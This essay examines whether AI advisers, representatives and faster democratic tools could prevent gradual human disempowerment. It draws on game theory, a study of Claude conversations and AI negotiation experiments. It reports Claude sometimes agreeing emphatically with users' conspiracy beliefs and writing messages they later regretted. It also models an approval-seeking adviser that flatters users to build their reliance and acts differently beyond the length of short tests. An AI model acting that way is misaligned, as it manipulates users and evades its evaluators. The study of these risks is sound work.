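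A sceptic in the online discussion of the 2025 paper gave a version of the argument that doesn't require rivals to agree. Before directors put an AI in charge of a company, they would ask how this would affect their own position. If they learned that they would lose control, they would choose something else out of self-interest, and shareholders would vote the same way. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, everyone else could take them to court. The sceptic accepted that some people might deceive others to gain power, but doubted that very powerful people would wait to ask for advice until their own organisations had misled them.

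Another participant replied that companies wouldn't have time. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its directors to think will lose to one that doesn't. The sceptic answered that directors don't have to review each decision, only to seek advice before changing who runs the company. This is a good answer when control changes at a single moment. The freight company had no such moment, because its managers handed over routes, then prices, then drafts of the investment plan, and no step looked like a change of control.

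A co-author of the 2025 paper asked who the "we" consulting the AI would be. Leaders can already get good advice and ignore it. One commenter cited Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls. They would have advised against the controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. The same commenter expected religious fundamentalists to avoid any AI known for talking people out of their faith. Companies that want those customers would have a reason to sell them a more agreeable AI. In Davidson's story of a world that prefers flattering AI, a few suppliers offer truthful AI, but their competitors deny that it is any more truthful, and most people ignore rigorous studies showing that it is.

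An AI adviser might also know the remedy but be unable to recommend it. The co-author imagined an AI telling a user that the government needs massive reform, then saying it can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offering mental health advice instead. The example exaggerates the problem for democracies, where an AI could lawfully help people campaign for a new voting system or a tax on computing. It is more realistic for countries that prohibit such campaigns, and a democracy that no longer needed its citizens might come to prohibit them too.

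### Why a truthful adviser might recommend delegating

Leaders may have no reason to act differently even if they ask, hear the truth and believe it. Suppose two freight companies each choose between keeping people in charge and delegating to AI. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company keeps people in charge | Second company delegates |
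|---|---|---|
| First company keeps people in charge | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| First company delegates | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

If the second company keeps people in charge, the first earns 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If the second delegates, the first earns 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Delegating earns more either way, so in a single round an adviser that serves the first company's profits has to recommend it. The adviser can truthfully add that both companies would be better off if neither delegated, but both boards can understand this and still delegate, earning 2 each.

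The result can change if the companies play every year without end, which is the kind of game Davidson has in mind. Suppose each promises to keep people in charge until the other delegates, and after that to delegate forever. Let *d* be how much a company values next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the promise is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*<sup>2</sup> + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

Breaking the promise brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*). Multiplying both values by 1 − *d* shows that keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*, or *d* ≥ ½. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's easily meets this condition.

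A company may value next year much less than this year if it expects the contest to end soon. If there is a 60% chance each year that one side wins permanently, next year counts for at most 40% as much as this year, and the promise to cooperate fails. This could happen with states and AI companies that believe a rival might gain a decisive lead. The leaders Davidson describes would then have the most trouble cooperating where the stakes are highest.

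Poor verification makes cooperation harder too. If a company can delegate secretly for *k* years before its rival notices, it earns 4 in each of those years, and the condition becomes *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ ½. With a delay of four years, *d* must be at least 0.84 instead of 0.5. A long delay is plausible, because a company can keep its managers and have them sign whatever the agents recommend.

More players mean more chances for a mistake to end the cooperation. Suppose each company has a 1% chance each year of appearing to have delegated when it hasn't. Two companies have an 82% chance of going ten years without a false alarm, while twenty have a 13% chance. A milder punishment, such as delegating for one year and then stopping, would make the cooperation more likely to survive a mistake but would deter cheating less.

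Aligned AI could make some of this easier. It might inspect a rival's records and report only whether people had really made the decisions, without revealing trade secrets. An AI adviser could also recommend that both companies support a law charging each of them more than $1 million a year for delegating. Each company would then earn more by keeping people in charge, whatever the other did. The law would also have to bind foreign competitors, so the difficulties of limiting delegation internationally would remain.

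David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the 2025 paper, agrees with Ryan Greenblatt and others that AI agents aligned with one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem for them. But he doubts that even fully aligned agents would necessarily solve collective problems in people's favour. He considers it an open empirical question whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might compete to make irreversible threats first. States with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out under it later.

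### What people accept from a chatbot

The adviser argument also assumes that people would use an adviser to see their situation more clearly. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, provides evidence on how people use AI now, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

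One study looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first. Or she might care about the forest but, short of time, let the AI write a public comment that doesn't express her view. Each of these conversations would distort her part in a public decision.

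A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
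| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about society and culture, or about health | About 5% each |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

At the rate in the first row, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, the AI seldom invented facts. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, for instance that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. In conversations about personal decisions, it wrote complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Some users wrote back that they regretted it and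 that the message "wasn't me".

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

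Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and showed signs of regret. A company that trained its AI on such ratings would learn about the harms that users recognise, but would also reward the AI for some that they don't.

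Anthropic's training may be less vulnerable than the raw ratings suggest. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers preferred by a model of the kind Anthropic uses in training. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged them nor corrected them.

These findings support the worry about unwelcome truths better than they support the larger argument. The researchers saw single conversations and usually couldn't observe a user's real values or what happened afterwards. Most people who ask for help with a difficult message probably get a better one. The data don't show whether users as a group had less influence over their employer or government.

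### An adviser that gains from being trusted

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) models what could happen if an adviser maximises its user's approval over a long relationship. The adviser can only talk, and the user is always free to ignore it. The model tracks reliance, *ε*, the fraction of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. For example, a driver might check an AI's directions at first, stop checking because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

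In each round the adviser either gives the most helpful answer or gives one that is more flattering or engaging and builds reliance. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

*ε*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the answer builds reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. The most helpful answer has an *η* of zero.

The paper's worked example sets *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at zero. An answer that builds reliance costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval immediately, because it is slightly less useful. But users who already defer to the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so the extra 0.01 of reliance earns about 0.01 points in every later round. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. If *n* rounds remain, building reliance in the first round therefore returns

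0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>).

With 14 rounds remaining, the return on building reliance is 0.097, which is too low to justify it. With 15 remaining, the return is 0.102, which is high enough. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to be purely helpful in a 15-round session and to start building reliance in a 16-round session, so a tester who ran only 15-round sessions would not see the problem. If the relationship has no end, the same formulas imply that the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time, and is purely helpful afterwards.

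Checking at launch that no single answer can influence the user too much doesn't help, because reliance on the adviser grows later. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the user can lose from then on. An employer might try to impose one by having staff make every fifth decision without AI. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. But a cap also limits good advice, and a memory wipe destroys useful knowledge of the user. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice already followed or restores skills the user has lost through lack of practice.

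The threshold of 16 rounds comes from invented numbers, so it shouldn't guide product design. The model also leaves out users who learn from the advice and form a better plan of their own. Its central assumption is that reliance raises approval. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are consistent with this but don't prove it.

An adviser that served its user's considered wishes would have no reason to build unwanted reliance. The model therefore describes misalignment, but this kind could easily arise because the user approves every step. The model's protections also apply to only one relationship at a time. For a whole society, officials would have to set and enforce the cap, and they would be taking advice from AI too.

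### Representatives that bargain for people

Unlike an adviser, an AI representative acts for its user. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives, partly because people are too slow to take part in a fast economy themselves. The most optimistic case for them builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by private bargaining if bargaining takes little enough time and money.

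Suppose a factory would gain $8,000 by working one night, and 500 neighbours would each accept $10 for the lost sleep. Compensation would cost $5,000, so everyone could benefit. But if negotiating with each neighbour costs the factory $20, the negotiations cost $10,000 and the deal fails. If AI agents can negotiate for 10 cents per neighbour, the negotiations cost $50 and the deal can go ahead.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents a positive vision of a society built on this kind of bargaining. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines agents that find partners, negotiate and check that others keep their promises. *The Coasean Singularity?* is more cautious, because companies will supply these agents and design them to make money. It also matters a great deal whether an agent works across many platforms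 or only inside one. An online store's own shopping agent, for example, may do little to find a better price elsewhere.

Anthropic has already tested AI representatives in trades of real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated for them with no further human involvement. *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which a participant got a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

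Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

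People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, average ratings were 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of the two mixed markets and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The participants were colleagues trading things they could do without, so the market was probably much friendlier than one where a company negotiates with its customers.

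Weaker agents also get worse deals in simulations, though the size of the loss varies widely. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. In a supply-chain test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 16% to 22% of cases, while the strongest never did. The second result suggests that a basic level of competence prevents the worst mistakes, but a small shop with a merely adequate agent might still pay 2% more than a supermarket for everything it buys.

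*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by a co-author of the 2025 paper, argues that companies and states will have AI representatives too. At present, people do a large company's thinking, so a clever customer can sometimes outwit it. A customer with a cheap model would probably lose to a company that can spend far more on computing. Even if all the agents were equally capable, a company's agents could share information and follow one plan, while the agents of a million customers would have different aims. The essay concludes that representatives help somewhat, but people also need a state committed to preserving their power.

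A representative also can't bargain for more than its user has to offer. Even the best negotiator can't get a translator more than the price of the computing that could replace her if her employer cares only about cost. Duvenaud compares such people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, but companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then rent ruins them. Easier bargaining would only make such sales quicker. The factory's neighbours were better off because they had a right to quiet nights that the factory had to buy, and only a state can create and protect such rights.

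*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for unequal agents: a basic service for everyone, and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely, but adds that agents could reduce online platforms' current power over their users. Matching agents by ability would work for two people trading a bicycle, but it would be harder to apply to a tenant whose landlord is a large company, since the tenant can't choose a landlord with a worse agent.

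One commenter on the essay proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that the AIs debate in something like a parliament as large as the population. The plan would also require a ban on stronger private agents, because wealthy or reckless people would otherwise pull ahead. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud argues that a state is unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise a coup or an effective protest, and that it will keep the most capable models for itself.

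### Faster democratic procedures

Governments have tried simpler ways of using software to consult people. In 2015, Taiwan used a program called Polis to find common ground on how to regulate Uber. Polis lets people vote on one another's short statements, then identifies those that appeal to groups that otherwise disagree. In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined Polis with AI summaries. In about a month, nearly 8,000 residents cast roughly a million votes on some 4,000 ideas for the area's future, far more than officials could have sorted by hand in that time.

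Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested AI as a mediator in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The study shows that AI can help strangers agree on a text, but not that a government would act on it, particularly if powerful companies opposed it.

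Large consultations are also easy to flood. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. Those fakes were fairly crude, but an organisation with good AI agents could now send millions of comments that each make a different and sensible argument. Checking that every participant is a real person would stop most of this, but a company could still give real people persuasive AI advisers.

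Faster procedures help only if voters' choices can still change policy. In the interview, Duvenaud expects politicians to end up passing on AI advice, and thinks voters may feel better represented at first. But he expects every party to promise human oversight, then find in office that it puts the country at too great a disadvantage in competition with others. A parliament that could pass a law in a day instead of a year would face the same pressure.

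Better tools for citizens could even lead governments to restrict protest. Duvenaud points out that states can tolerate people who block roads because most of them soon have to go back to work. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of AI help, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. This prediction is speculative, but it suggests that people should secure their political rights before they lose their jobs.

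### Research on whole systems

Researchers have made little progress on aligning whole economies and states with people's interests. Duvenaud says the work is still at the "beta" stage, and has described it elsewhere as much less ready for new researchers than work on deceptive AI.

One project he mentions would train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and ask them to predict what happened next. If they did well, people would have some evidence for trusting current models' answers about what would follow from different policies, which would make the adviser argument more credible. However, there is no record of what would have happened under policies that governments rejected, and no country before 1950 had an economy that could run without human labour.

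Duvenaud also wants societies to treat the written principles that guide AI systems as seriously as national constitutions. In a small test of public involvement in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable. But the participants could not make Anthropic use their principles in its products. A public vote on an AI's principles would give people lasting influence only if the developer had to follow the result.

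Other researchers have proposed designing markets for AI agents before such markets develop by accident. For instance, everyone's agent could receive the same budget in an auction for scarce resources, so that wealth wouldn't decide who won. Some agents could still be better at bidding than others, though, and *Project Deal* suggests that people with worse agents might never find out that they were at a disadvantage.

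Whether such a market could be fair depends on how agents of different ability bargain with one another. The research group behind the essay on AI representatives tried to study this by having various AIs negotiate and look for compromises, but it had to cut the work to almost nothing because it couldn't pay for the engineering and computing.
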